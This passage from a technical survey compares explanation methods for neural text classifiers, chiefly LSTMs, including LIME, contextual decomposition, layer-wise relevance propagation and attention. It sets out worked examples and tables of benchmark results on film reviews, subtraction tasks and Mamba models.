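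In the verb test, LIMSSE was barely better than always choosing the word just before the verb, and far worse than blanking single words. This is because the LSTM predicts the verb as if it came right after each substring. After "by the editor", it predicts a singular verb because of "editor", so LIMSSE gives "editor" a high score even though the subject is "link". Poerner and colleagues show one explanation in which LIMSSE highlighted every singular noun, whatever its role in the sentence.

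LIMSSE did better on the LSTM's mistakes. For these, the top word had to be a noun with the grammatical number that the LSTM had wrongly predicted. LIMSSE on the class score found one in 55 percent of cases, compared with 57 percent for cell decomposition and 52 percent for LRP. Many of these mistakes probably come from a noun close to the verb, which a short substring can contain.

The human markings are the weakest evidence in the table. "Kolstad", the surname of one newsgroup member, occurs 13 times in the collection, 11 of them in posts about electronics. A classifier is likely to use it, and LRP marked it as relevant, but the human annotator did not. An explanation can therefore score lower in this column because it is faithful to the classifier.

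Poerner and colleagues did not test the original LIME, so LIMSSE's good results on pasted documents do not show that sampling substrings works better than LIME's random deletion.

### The original LIME on an LSTM

Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, tested LIME on bidirectional LSTMs and two other kinds of network. The tasks were classifying film reviews, classifying tweets and deciding whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. They masked the top-scoring 10 percent of words, then 20 percent and so on, and measured how quickly performance fell. A smaller area under the resulting curve means the method found words the network depended on more.

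| Method, for the LSTMs | Sentence pairs | Film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 51.9 | 44.4 | 55.0 |
| Occlusion | 54.7 | 45.0 | 48.7 |
| Gradient × input, unsigned | 38.0 | 36.0 | 36.8 |
| Random ranking | 56.1 | 49.3 | 56.5 |

LIME was only slightly better than a random ranking, and on sentence pairs and tweets the gap was smaller than the variation between LSTMs trained from different random starting points. By the paper's operation counts, LIME also required about 47 times as much computation as the gradient method on tweets and about 100,000 times as much on film reviews, which averaged 835 words. The film-review LSTM was a poor classifier, with an F1 score of 0.567, so its explanations are less informative than those for the other two tasks.

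The success of unsigned gradients in the masking test is surprising, since a similar method was hardly better than chance on Poerner and colleagues' newsgroup documents. An unsigned score shows how much a word matters but not which label it favours. That is enough in the masking test, where a method only has to find influential words. In a pasted document, however, a sentence about religion may strongly reduce the network's score for "electronics", so an unsigned method can pick a word from the wrong sentence. Poerner and colleagues suspect that this is why the method failed.

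In a third comparison, Bastings and colleagues planted word pairs in the text, so the correct words were known. For an LSTM trained on film-review sentences, signed gradient × input found the pair with a precision of 0.92, while the unsigned gradient reached 0.51. On BERT, the unsigned gradient found the pair every time. A ranking of explanation methods for transformers may therefore be wrong for LSTMs.

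Another weakness of the masking test is that it judges explanations by the network's response to damaged texts, which is unreliable for the reasons above. Poerner and colleagues raise this objection to tests that delete words. LIME's poor result is still a bad sign, because LIME also relies on damaged texts, so this weakness might have been expected to help it.

### More natural replacements

Kim and colleagues replace a word with likely alternatives instead of a blank. To score word $i$ of a text $x$, they estimate what the network would predict without knowing that word:

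$$p(y \mid x_{-i}) = \sum_{v} p(y \mid v, x_{-i}) \; p(v \mid x_{-i})$$

The first probability is the network's output with candidate $v$ in the gap. The second is BERT's estimate of how likely $v$ is in that position. To save time, the method skips candidates with a likelihood below 0.00001 and rescales the rest. The word's score is the difference between the label's log-odds for the original text and the log-odds computed from this average.

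Kim and colleagues applied the method to a bidirectional LSTM, a convolutional network and BERT, all trained on film-review sentences, and to another bidirectional LSTM for sentence pairs. On the film reviews, words people tagged as neutral got an average score of 0.053, against 0.175 with blanking. When the researchers replaced the top-scoring words, the area under the curve was 0.497, compared with 0.528 for blanking and 0.517 for an "unknown" placeholder. The gain is small, and the test may favour their method because both use BERT to choose replacement words. They report one figure per method for this comparison, so the LSTM's contribution is unclear.

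Natural replacements also change what a score means. In "a bit disappointing", the method counts "bit" as evidence against a negative label, because likely alternatives such as "very" would make the sentence harsher. That is reasonable, but a reader who sees only a highlighted "bit" cannot tell what the method compared it with.

### Scores for phrases

Even with better replacements for removed words, scores for single words cannot represent the interaction between "not" and "good". Jin and colleagues address this by scoring phrases as well as words. Their sampling and occlusion method uses a language model to rewrite up to ten words around a phrase, then blanks the phrase and records the change in the network's output. It repeats this for 20 different contexts and averages the results. The method aims to give "good" a score that does not depend on the "not" before it, and to score "not good"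 separately.

The interaction is then the phrase's score minus the sum of its parts' scores. In the invented example, measured from the empty text, "not good" scores −0.4, "good" +0.4 and "not" −0.2, so the interaction is −0.6. A reader who sees all three scores can tell that the network treats "good" as praise and that "not" reverses it.

Jin and colleagues tested this on LSTMs and BERT. The table compares the scores for phrases from film reviews with people's ratings of the same phrases:

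| Method | Correlation for the LSTM | Correlation for BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.490 | 0.408 |
| Running the network on the phrase alone | 0.559 | 0.489 |
| Sampling and occlusion | 0.565 | 0.663 |

Sampling helped considerably for BERT, but for the LSTM it added almost nothing over running the model once on the phrase alone. That single run therefore seems a good start for someone who wants to know how an LSTM handles "not good". However, these correlations measure plausibility, and if an LSTM misinterpreted a phrase, a faithful explanation would have to differ from people's judgments.

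Jin and colleagues used the weights of a linear bag-of-words classifier as the reference for single-word explanations. For the LSTM, word scores from the sampling-and-occlusion method had a correlation of 0.723 with these weights, compared with 0.649 for ordinary occlusion. This test assumes that the LSTM uses words in roughly the same way as the linear model, which is least likely when the LSTM relies on word order.

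### Altered texts written by language models

More recent methods use large language models to write the altered texts. *LLiMe* (Angiulli, De Luca and colleagues, 2025) generates neighbouring texts that cover all the classes and may contain words absent from the original. It also generates edits that would change the classifier's decision. However, if a free paraphrase changes the vocabulary, syntax and tone together, a linear surrogate cannot separate their effects on the output.

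LIME-LLM, which Mihaila and colleagues proposed in 2026, avoids this by leaving every unmasked word unchanged and producing one text for each pattern of masked words. In their comparison on BERT, LLiMe agreed less well with human markings on film-review sentences than ordinary LIME did (0.439 against 0.510, where 0.5 is chance). LLiMe did better than LIME on hate speech and ungrammatical sentences, but it produced no valid explanation for 86 percent of the hate-speech texts, probably because safety filters blocked the paraphrases.

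LIME-LLM's results depend on the language model that replaces the masked words. It scored 0.681 on the film-review sentences with Claude Sonnet 4.5 but 0.578 with GPT-4.1. Some replacements are meant to push the text towards another label, so a masked word's score partly reflects how forcefully the language model rewrote it.

Mihaila and colleagues did not test LIME-LLM on recurrent networks. It might also help explain an LSTM, since its fluent replacements would avoid broken sentences, but it would still give each word a single weight, which would hide the interaction between "not" and "good".

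## Methods built for LSTMs: movie-review phrases and a subtraction task

LIME and occlusion run an LSTM on altered texts, so they cannot fully separate a word's effect from the damage done to the text by removing it. Contextual decomposition and layer-wise relevance propagation leave the text intact and work from the network's equations. Contextual decomposition tracks a phrase's contribution forwards through the LSTM's memory and can score "not good" as a unit. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the output and passes the score backwards to the words. Both find influential words in film reviews, but only relevance propagation passes a test in which an LSTM subtracts one number from another.

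### Separating a phrase from its context

Contextual decomposition explains one phrase at a time, which can be a single word. At every step, Murdoch and colleagues write the LSTM's hidden state and its memory as sums of two parts:

$$h_t = \beta_t + \gamma_t \qquad c_t = \beta^c_t + \gamma^c_t$$

The $\beta$ parts contain the contribution of the phrase alone, and the $\gamma$ parts contain everything else, including interactions between the phrase and its context. After the last word, the class scores are $W\beta_T + W\gamma_T$, where $W$ holds the output weights and $W\beta_T$ is the phrase's score. This score is one term in a sum that goes into a softmax, so it has the same scale as a weight times a feature value in logistic regression.

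The hard part is splitting the gates. A gate applies the sigmoid function to a sum of up to four inputs (the current word, the phrase so far, the context so far and a bias), and the sigmoid of a sum is not the sum of the sigmoids. Contextual decomposition adds the inputs one at a time, records how much each one changes the result, and averages over all the possible orders. For tanh with two inputs, the share of the first is

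$$L(y_1) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\big[\tanh(y_1) - \tanh(0)\big] + \big[\tanh(y_1 + y_2) - \tanh(y_2)\big]\Big)$$

Shapley values use the same averaging. Murdoch and colleagues got better results when the bias always came first.

The memory entry from the first section shows how this works. The candidate update for "bad" was −0.8, and the input gate stood at 0.9 after "was" and at 0.1 after "not". Suppose the gate's bias is zero, "was" has no effect on the gate, and the update comes from "bad" alone. Then "bad" must add 2.2 to the gate's input and "not" must subtract 4.4. With the bias first, the gate starts at 0.50:

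| Order | Change from "bad" | Change from "not" |
|---|---|---|
| "bad", then "not" | 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40 | 0.10 − 0.90 = −0.80 |
| "not", then "bad" | 0.10 − 0.01 = 0.09 | 0.01 − 0.50 = −0.49 |
| Average | 0.24 | −0.64 |

The gate's value of 0.10 is now a sum of three parts, and multiplying it by the update gives

$$(0.50 + 0.24 - 0.64) \times (-0.8) = -0.40 - 0.19 + 0.51 = -0.08$$

If the phrase is "bad", the first two products go to $\beta$ because they involve only "bad" and the bias. The third involves "not", so it goes to $\gamma$. "Bad" therefore gets −0.59 and remains clearly negative, while the +0.51 measures the effect of "not" on it.

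In the general case the gate and the update have four parts each, which makes 16 products. While the current word belongs to the phrase, the phrase's share of the new material is

$$\beta^u_t = (i_x + i_\beta + i_b) \odot (g_x + g_\beta + g_b) - i_b \odot g_b$$

where the subscripts mark the parts from the current word ($x$), the phrase so far ($\beta$) and the bias ($b$). That is eight of the 16 products. The other eight are the seven that involve the context and the product of the two biases, which belongs to no word. The old memory gets the same treatment: the phrase keeps $(f_x + f_\beta + f_b) \odot \beta^c_{t-1}$. Once the phrase has ended, any product that involves the current word goes to $\gamma$.

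Murdoch and colleagues do not split the output gate, because splitting it did not improve their results. A phrase's score therefore still depends somewhat on its context, since the output gate responds to every word so far. The averaging has a similar effect. In the example, "bad" gets −0.59 after "not" but −0.72 after "was".

Saphra and Lopez (2020), in *LSTMs Compose—and Learn—Bottom-Up*, checked the method on LSTM language models and found that the two parts add up to the network's output with an average error below 0.001 percent. They warn that this figure doesn't measure errors in how the method divides credit between the phrase and its interactions. Changing words outside the phrase might change the phrase's own part, although it mostly should not.

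### Opposite sentiments in one review

The best-known example of contextual decomposition is "used to be my favorite", from a Yelp review. "Favorite" is a strongly positive word, but four other explanation methods scored it as neutral or highly negative because the whole phrase is negative. Contextual decomposition scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative.

To see whether this was typical, Murdoch and colleagues searched the Yelp reviews for phrases of up to five words that contained a shorter phrase with the opposite sentiment. They used a logistic regression on word sequences to label phrases as positive or negative. The other methods gave the positive and negative inner phrases almost the same distribution of scores, while contextual decomposition clearly separated them.

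A second search used film reviews in which a long phrase, one third to two thirds of the text, had the opposite sentiment to the whole review. In one, the reviewer praises an actress and then complains that her choices are becoming harder to understand. Human labels gave the expected sentiment of each phrase. The last column of the table below gives a Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is 1 if every positive phrase scores above every negative one and 0 if positive phrases show no tendency to score higher. The other two columns compare each method's scores for single words with the weights of a linear classifier.

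| Method | Correlation with linear weights, film reviews | Correlation with linear weights, Yelp | Separation of long phrases, film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × embedding | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.61 |
| Blanking one word or phrase | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| Cell decomposition | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Contextual decomposition | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.74 |

Integrated gradients scored 87 percent of the positive phrases as negative. The comparison was harder for the three methods that score only single words, because the researchers had to add up the word scores to score each phrase. If a method has already spread the effect of a later complaint over the earlier praise, adding up the word scores doesn't correct the error.

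Contextual decomposition can also measure negation directly. Murdoch and colleagues calculated interactions for phrases such as "isn't a bad film" and "isn't very interesting", as Jin and colleagues later did with their own phrase scores. For the memory entry above, "not bad" scores −0.08, "bad" scores −0.59 and "not" scores zero, so subtracting the word scores from the phrase score gives an interaction of +0.51. In the trained LSTM, the interactions for positive and negative negations lay at opposite extremes of all the interactions measured. Blanking phrases instead gave overlapping values for the two kinds of negation, many of them near zero.

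Since $\beta_T$ is a vector, it can also show which phrases the LSTM treats alike. The nearest neighbours of the interaction for "not bad" included "never dull" and "never fails", which suggests the network had learned something general about negation instead of memorising particular word pairs.

### The dispute over linear weights

The correlations with linear weights are the most contested part of this evidence. Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019) argue in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* that a bag-of-words model's weights cannot be the standard for explaining an LSTM, because the bag-of-words model does not use word order or context and an LSTM can. They make the same objection to the phrase tests, because a linear model's score or a person's label for a phrase does not reflect the rest of the sentence.

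For this test, Murdoch and colleagues claim only that an LSTM's word scores should be meaningfully related to the weights of an accurate logistic regression, because people generally accept those weights as sensible measures of importance. They call this the base case and then turn to phrases, where they expect the LSTM to differ.

This seems a reasonable first check. Most words in a film review have the same sentiment in most sentences, so scores unrelated to the linear weights would need explaining. But the test cannot rank methods that pass it. Even a perfectly faithful method would fall short of a correlation of 1 wherever the LSTM uses context, by an unknown amount. The difference between 0.76 and 0.72 could mean that contextual decomposition is more faithful, or that it misses more of what the LSTM does with word order.

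The table above supports this reading. Cell decomposition had the highest correlation on Yelp and the worst separation of long phrases in movie reviews. Gradient × embedding had the lowest correlation on both datasets and the second-best separation. The linear weights also depend on the penalty used in training and on which words occur together, as in the hotel reviews, so they are not a fixed standard. A better test needs a task that depends on order and has a known right answer.

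### Passing a score back through the network

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, began as a method for image classifiers. It takes the network's score for one class and divides it among the units that produced it, then divides each unit's share among the units below, until it reaches the words. The total should stay the same at each step, a property called conservation. For a unit $z_j$ that adds up weighted inputs $z_i w_{ij}$ and a bias, the rule is

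$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \epsilon \,\text{sign}(z_j)} \, R_j$$

$R_j$ is the relevance that has reached unit $j$, and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. Each input receives a share of $R_j$ proportional to what it added to the sum.

On a linear classifier, this rule correctly gives each word its weight times its TF-IDF value if $\epsilon$ is zero. The restaurant review had a score of −0.81, of which "bad" supplied −0.95, and LRP assigns "bad" a relevance of (−0.95 / −0.81) × (−0.81) = −0.95. No word receives any of the 0.2 bias. In an LSTM, relevance passes unchanged through the sigmoid and tanh functions, and a word's relevance is the sum over all the entries of its embedding.

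The linear rule does not cover gates, which multiply instead of adding. Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, proposed giving the gate nothing. If $z_j = z_g \cdot z_s$, where $z_g$ is the gate and $z_s$ the signal it controls, then

$$R_g = 0 \qquad R_s = R_j$$

They argue that the gate's influence is already accounted for, because the gate determined how much of the signal reached the next layer and therefore how much relevance came back. Others have divided the relevance between the gate and the signal, either evenly or in proportion to their values.

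The choice affects what the scores mean. Here is how three methods explain the −0.08 that "not bad" adds to the memory entry:

| Method | "bad" | "not" | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | −0.08 | +0.64 | |
| Contextual decomposition | −0.59 | 0 | +0.51 |
| LRP, gate gets nothing | −0.08 | 0 | |

LRP correctly shows that little of "bad" got through, but it does not show that "not" was the reason. In a real LSTM, "not" also contributes to the memory directly and affects later candidate updates, so it usually gets a score. In their 2017 experiments, Arras and colleagues found that the score's sign depended on what followed. In explanations for the label "very negative", "not" counted as evidence for the label when it came before "good" or "funny" and against it when it came before "horrible".

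The 2019 paper measured this on short artificial texts. In 213 pairs of a negation and a positive word that the LSTM labelled negative, the negation scored 2.5 on average in favour of "negative", and the positive word scored −1.4. With an intensifier in between, as in "not very good", the negation averaged 2.74, the intensifier −0.34 and the positive word −2.00, so the intensifier also counted against "negative".

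These averages cover only texts that the network handled correctly. An LSTM can learn that "not bad" is praise, but when Arras and colleagues tested this one on negated negative words, it labelled 99 percent of them negative or very negative. Explanations can reveal such failures. The network labelled "it never fails to engage us" very negative, and LRP showed that it relied on "fails" and ignored "never".

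### Adding and subtracting two numbers

Arras and colleagues designed their 2019 test to have an unambiguous right answer. The LSTM reads a sequence in which each position has two slots, one holding a number and the other holding zero. The number is in the first slot at two random positions and in the second slot everywhere else. The network must add the numbers at those two positions, or subtract the later one from the earlier one, and ignore the rest.

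For example, in the sequence (0, 0.7), (0.9, 0), (0, 0.5), (0.6, 0), the relevant numbers are 0.9 and 0.6, so the correct answer is 0.3. A correct explanation gives the second position +0.9, the fourth −0.6 and the others zero. Across many sequences, a method's scores for the first relevant number should have a correlation of +100 percent with that number, and its scores for the second should have a correlation of −100 percent with the second number.

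The LSTMs had a single hidden unit and 17 trained parameters. The researchers trained them on 10,000 sequences of four to ten positions and computed explanations for 2,500 sequences of 13 or 14. They kept 50 networks for each task, all of which solved it almost perfectly, so errors in the explanations could not come from wrong answers. The table gives averages over these networks. Its last column shows the share of the total score, ignoring signs, assigned to the two relevant numbers in the subtraction task.

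| Method | Addition: first, second number | Subtraction: first number | Subtraction: second number | Share on the two numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct explanation | +100, +100 | +100 | −100 | 100% |
| LRP, gate gets nothing | 100.0, 100.0 | 98.5 | −99.3 | 99.3% |
| Gradient × input | 100.0, 100.0 | 97.9 | −98.8 | 98.3% |
| Occlusion | 100.0, 100.0 | 99.0 | −69.0 | 25.4% |
| Contextual decomposition | 100.0, 100.0 | −25.9 | −50.0 | 49.4% |
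| LRP, even split | 29.0, 51.5 | 7.7 | −28.9 | 42.3% |
| LRP, proportional split | 0.8, 10.1 | 3.1 | −8.4 | 15.0% |

Contextual decomposition and occlusion look perfect on addition. Because addition does not depend on order, a network can solve it with gates that hardly change. Its memory then becomes a plain sum, and any method that works on a linear model will succeed. To subtract, the LSTM must treat the second number differently because another number came before it. Its gates have to respond to the earlier part of the sequence, and methods that handle gates badly start to fail.

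Arras and colleagues suspect that contextual decomposition fails because the gates saturate. When a gate is close to 0 or 1, its response to one input depends heavily on the others, and averaging over orders gives a poor approximation. The results also varied greatly between networks, with a standard deviation of 39 points for the first number. The researchers are unlikely to have caused the failure by using the method poorly, since they changed one line of its published code and this improved its results in all their experiments.

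For occlusion, they point out that every training sequence had two relevant numbers, so blanking one creates a sequence unlike those in training. That does not explain why about three quarters of the total score fell on irrelevant numbers. Blanking any position leaves two zeros, a combination that never occurred in training, so the network may have responded to the blank itself.

The test is limited because the answer is still a weighted sum of two inputs, even though the network must track order. This is why gradient × input does so well. No input works like "not", which mainly changes the effect of another word. Earlier versions of the task included special markers for the numbers to add, but Arras and colleagues removed them because it is unclear what score a marker should get. It is also unclear what score to give negation, which contextual decomposition was built to explain.

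Some of contextual decomposition's errors on the second number could also come from a different definition of a score. The correct explanation gives the second number a negative score, although it counts negatively only because another number came first. Contextual decomposition is designed to assign such effects to the interaction, just as it keeps "favorite" positive after "used to be". But the first number's score should rise with its value under either definition, and on average it tended to fall.

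The result is still a serious reason for caution about contextual decomposition. The method gets the sign wrong on a 17-parameter network, which is about the easiest LSTM to explain, so its explanations of other LSTMs need independent support.

### Removing words from film reviews

The same researchers then compared the methods on an LSTM with five sentiment labels, from very negative to very positive. They removed up to three words from each of 1,849 film-review sentences. If the network had labelled a sentence correctly, they removed the words with the highest scores for the true label first, which should make the network label it wrongly. If the network had labelled it wrongly, they removed the words with the lowest scores for the true label first, which should correct the label. They scaled the results so that random removal scores 0 and occlusion based on probabilities scores 100.

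| Method | Breaking correct labels | Correcting wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, probability | 100 | 100 |
| Occlusion, class score | 96 | 50 |
| LRP, gate gets nothing | 97 | 49 |
| Contextual decomposition | 92 | 36 |
| Gradient × input | 66 | 31 |
| Unsigned gradient | 35 | −18 |
| LRP, proportional split | 15 | 11 |
| LRP, even split | −3 | 3 |

Occlusion has an unfair advantage because it chooses words by almost the same operation that the test uses to judge them. LRP performs nearly as well without removing any words. Other rules for dividing relevance at a gate do little better than chance, so LRP's success on LSTMs depends on the rule that assigns no relevance to the gate.

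Contextual decomposition fails the subtraction task but does nearly as well as LRP at finding words whose removal makes a correct classification wrong. Film reviews probably resemble addition more than subtraction, since removing "terrible" makes a negative review less negative almost regardless of the words around it. Gradient × input passes the subtraction test but finds influential words less reliably in real sentences. Arras and colleagues therefore call the arithmetic test necessary but not sufficient.

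The evidence favors LRP for single-word scores. LRP also did well in the verb-agreement test by Poerner and colleagues, though that test did not include contextual decomposition. But LRP does not give interactions between words a separate score, so checking whether an LSTM has learned how "not" changes "good" still requires contextual decomposition or a method like that of Jin and colleagues.

### What became of these methods

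Contextual decomposition has mostly changed its purpose. Saphra and Lopez used it to study how LSTMs combine words instead of to explain labels. For two words or phrases $A$ and $B$, they measured

$$DI(A, B) = \frac{\lVert h_{A \cup B} - (h_A + h_B) \rVert}{\lVert h_{A \cup B} \rVert}$$

where each $h$ is the part of the hidden state that contextual decomposition assigns to those words. The value is zero if the parts simply add up. Among words equally far apart in a sentence, it was generally higher for words with a close grammatical relationship, which suggests that the LSTMs built up meaning partly along grammatical lines.

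Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) extended the method to transformers in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition*. Their $\beta$ can measure the contribution of an internal component, such as an attention head, as well as that of a word, so the method can identify circuits, the small parts of a network responsible for a particular behaviour. On three standard tasks, it recovered circuits that researchers had traced by hand, with an average area under the ROC curve of 0.97.

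*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) traces the extension of LRP from image networks to recurrent networks, transformers and finally state-space models such as Mamba. Work on LSTMs continues, and *Explaining Temporal Graph Neural Networks via Feature-induced Information Flow* (2026) derives relevance rules for LSTM cells inside networks that process changing graphs. But the newer recurrent layers matter more in practice. Some language models mix ordinary attention with linear attention, a relative of these layers. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) finds that the linear layers in such models help determine what the ordinary attention looks up.

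Mamba's memory resembles that of an LSTM:

$$h_t = \bar{A}_t h_{t-1} + \bar{B}_t x_t \qquad y_t = C_t h_t$$

In Mamba, $\bar{A}_t$ acts like a forget gate and $\bar{B}_t$ like an input gate, and both depend on the input. *MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) treats $\bar{A}_t$, $\bar{B}_t$ and $C_t$ as constants when passing relevance back, so the gates receive no relevance. On film reviews, this raised the word-removal score from 0.577 to 1.978.

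For Mamba's output gate, the even split worked better than giving the gate nothing, scoring 1.978 against 1.577. This reverses the LSTM result, so the best rule for a gate in one architecture may work badly in another. A possible reason is that Mamba's output gate can take values outside the range 0 to 1, so it may carry content of its own as well as control how much passes through.

Tests also conflict for Mamba models. MambaLRP had the best word-removal scores in its designers' comparison, but Pitorro and Treviso (2025), in *LaTIM*, tested it on a task with a known answer. A Mamba model repeated a sequence, and the explanation had to trace each repeated item to its original. MambaLRP scored 0.40, where 0.5 is chance, while three versions of their own method scored between 0.85 and 0.88. Their method writes the memory as one term per input, like the unrolled sum for $c_T$ in the first section.

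In *Always Keep Your Promises*, Lee and Millan Arias (2025) try to make LRP work without new rules for each architecture. They define LRP for 47 basic operations, such as addition and multiplication, and apply it to 15 architectures, including Mamba, without architecture-specific code. This makes LRP much easier to use, but a general rule for multiplication does not distinguish a gate from a signal, and the LSTM results depended on that distinction.

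In *MambaLIFT*, Kakati and Puhan (2026) treat products differently in a Mamba model for images. They explain how the output differs from the output for a reference input, and when two factors change together, each receives half of their joint effect. If the reference for the "not bad" entry were a blank text with a gate of 0.5 and an update of zero, their rules would give "bad" −0.40 and "not" +0.32. These scores add up to −0.08, as do those from LRP (−0.08 and 0) and contextual decomposition (−0.59 and +0.51).

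Conservation therefore cannot show which division is right. Kakati and Puhan describe it as an accounting property that does not establish causal validity, and one of the faults they deliberately introduced into their program left the totals intact. Replacing parts of an image, their equivalent of removing words, was also inconclusive. MambaLIFT clearly beat MambaLRP when the replacement was a uniform colour, but only about matched it when the replacement was blurred.

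## The same reviews given to several models: whether explanations name the same words

Two classifiers can give a review the same label for different reasons. Explanation methods can also select different words for the same classifier. In *Many Faces of Feature Importance*, Lai, Cai and Tan measured both effects by explaining the same texts with several models and methods. The resulting lists of important words often had little in common. Whether this disagreement means that any of the lists are wrong depends partly on what attention weights mean, which researchers have disputed since 2019.

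### Counting shared words

Lai and colleagues used 12,000 Yelp reviews, single sentences from film reviews, and the deceptive hotel reviews. On each dataset they trained a linear SVM, XGBoost (which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees), an LSTM with attention, and BERT, which was the most accurate on all three. They scored the words of each test text with LIME, with SHAP and with a built-in score that differed between models:

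| Model | Built-in score of a word |
|---|---|
| Linear SVM | Size of its weight, ignoring the sign |
| XGBoost | Average reduction in training loss when a tree splits on the word |
| LSTM with attention | Attention weight, averaged over the word's occurrences |
| BERT | Attention weight from the text's first token in the last layer, averaged over 12 heads |

They left out the plain LSTM because it has no generally accepted built-in score. An attention layer supplies one.

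To compare two explanations, the researchers took the $k$ highest-scoring words from each and computed the Jaccard similarity of the two sets, the number of shared words divided by the number of different words in both sets together:

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

One of the Yelp reviews praises a burrito restaurant. These are its top ten words by built-in score, in alphabetical order:

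| Model | Top ten words |
|---|---|
| SVM | always, can, even, favorite, fresh, park, prepared, quick, sauce, seating |
| XGBoost | always, and, at, can, even, favorite, fresh, is, quick, to |
| LSTM | always, be, enough, favorite, fresh, ingredients, me, prepared, quick, relatively |
| BERT | dinner, enough, I, ingredients, me, places, quick, relatively, typically, full stop |

The SVM and XGBoost share six words: "always", "can", "even", "favorite", "fresh" and "quick". Together their lists contain 14 different words, so the similarity is 6/14, or 0.43. The SVM and BERT share only "quick", for a similarity of 1/19, or 0.05. The review has about 55 different words, so two random lists of ten would share about two.

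The measure is stricter than it looks, because two lists that share half their words score only 0.33. But it ignores the order of the words and the direction of their effect. If one explanation listed "fresh" as evidence of a positive review and the other as evidence of a negative one, the word would still count as shared.

### Which explanations agreed

With every explanation method, the important words for the SVM and XGBoost overlapped more with each other than with those for the LSTM or BERT. The overlap was greatest between an SVM with an L1 penalty and one with an L2 penalty. For the top one or two words of a film-review sentence, the words picked by the built-in scores of XGBoost and the LSTM matched less often than random choices would.

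LIME generally made the models look more alike, as it did for most pairs in the burrito review:

| Pair of models | Similarity, built-in scores | Similarity, LIME |
|---|---|---|
| SVM and XGBoost | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| SVM and LSTM | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| XGBoost and LSTM | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| SVM and BERT | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| LSTM and BERT | 0.33 | 0.25 |

Lai and colleagues suggest this is because LIME depends only on a model's outputs, not on how the model works. Two accurate models will give similar outputs for many altered versions of a review. However, LIME could also miss real differences between the models, such as how the LSTM handles negation.

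When the methods explained the same model, they agreed least on the LSTM and BERT, where LIME and SHAP differed especially widely. LIME and SHAP did not consistently agree with each other more than with the built-in scores, even within a single dataset. The researchers had expected them to, since both treat a prediction as a sum of word scores. The explanations did not agree much better on the single most important word than on the top ten.

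Models that gave a review the same label did not reliably name the same words in their explanations either, so a matching label from a second classifier does not confirm the reason for the first. When the SVM and the LSTM gave a hotel review the same label, their explanations overlapped less than when they gave different labels, whichever explanation method the researchers used. The same was true of LIME on the Yelp reviews, but film-review sentences mostly showed the opposite.

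Longer texts usually had less overlap. Chance explains part of this, because two random lists of ten words share two on average in a text with 50 different words, but only one in a text with 100. Noise may also contribute, since two noisy rankings of a long review can disagree even if both methods would agree with unlimited computing. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) found that word rankings based on estimated Shapley values become less stable as texts get longer, with a significant decline by 20 tokens.

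The LSTM's important words also varied more from text to text. Lai and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is high when many different words appear in the lists rather than the same few. Some of the difference in the built-in scores follows from how they are defined. The SVM has one fixed weight per word, so if "fresh" outranks "quick" in one review, it does so in every review that contains both. XGBoost's built-in scores are also fixed, but an LSTM computes new attention weights for each text.

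### An SVM without probabilities

LIME works with probabilities, but the SVM produced only labels, so Lai and colleagues gave LIME a probability of 0.999 for one label and 0.001 for the other. They also used 1,000 altered versions per text instead of LIME's default of 5,000.

When a classifier returns only a hard label, deletions that leave the label unchanged give LIME no information. In a clearly positive review, the label usually changes only after many words are deleted, and LIME gives little weight to versions missing that many words.

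The remaining evidence is noisy. Suppose a tenth of the versions, after weighting, have a different label from the original. The output then has a standard deviation of 0.3. By the earlier estimate, 1,000 of LIME's weighted versions carry about as much information as 660 equally weighted ones, so the typical random error in a word's score is about 0.025. A word that changes the probability of a positive label by two percentage points would be hard to tell from an irrelevant one.

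This may be why LIME's list for the SVM on the burrito review includes "the", "be" and "you", and shares only five words with the list of the largest weights. But the two lists would differ somewhat even with perfect sampling, because the built-in score is the weight alone, whereas LIME estimates the weight times the word's value in the review. This can raise the score of a repeated word such as "the", which occurs four times.

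The flaw probably did not produce the main findings. Random errors in the SVM's LIME scores should make its lists less like those of other models, but LIME increased the overlap. These errors should also reduce agreement between LIME and other methods on the SVM, although agreement was even lower on the LSTM. The true differences may be larger than the published ones. Giving LIME the SVM's raw score would have avoided the problem, and running LIME twice on each model would have shown how much of the disagreement was noise.

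### Whether attention is an explanation

The LSTM's built-in scores raise a more fundamental problem. An attention layer multiplies each hidden state $h_t$ by its attention weight $\alpha_t$ and adds up the results. If the output layer is linear with weights $\theta$, the class score, apart from any bias, is

$$z = \sum_t \alpha_t \, (\theta \cdot h_t)$$

This has the form of a linear classifier, but in a bidirectional LSTM each $h_t$ can contain information from the whole text, not just the word at position $t$. If "waste" has influenced every hidden state in a film review so that $\theta \cdot h_t$ is −4 at every position, then $z$ is −4 whatever the attention weights are, because they add up to one.

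In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) examined a negative film review to which an LSTM gave a 0.01 probability of a positive label. The attention weights highlighted "waste". When they moved the attention to other words, including "was", the probability stayed at 0.01. Shuffling the weights at random changed the probability by a median of 0.006.

They first tested whether attention agrees with other measures of importance, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair of words in the same order and 0 if they are unrelated. One comparison used the gradient, with the attention weights held fixed, and another used the change in output when a word is left out. They also tested a simpler network that processes each word separately before attention combines them. Ranges in the table cover the two classes of each dataset:

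| Texts | LSTM attention and gradient | LSTM attention and leaving out a word | Simpler network, attention and gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
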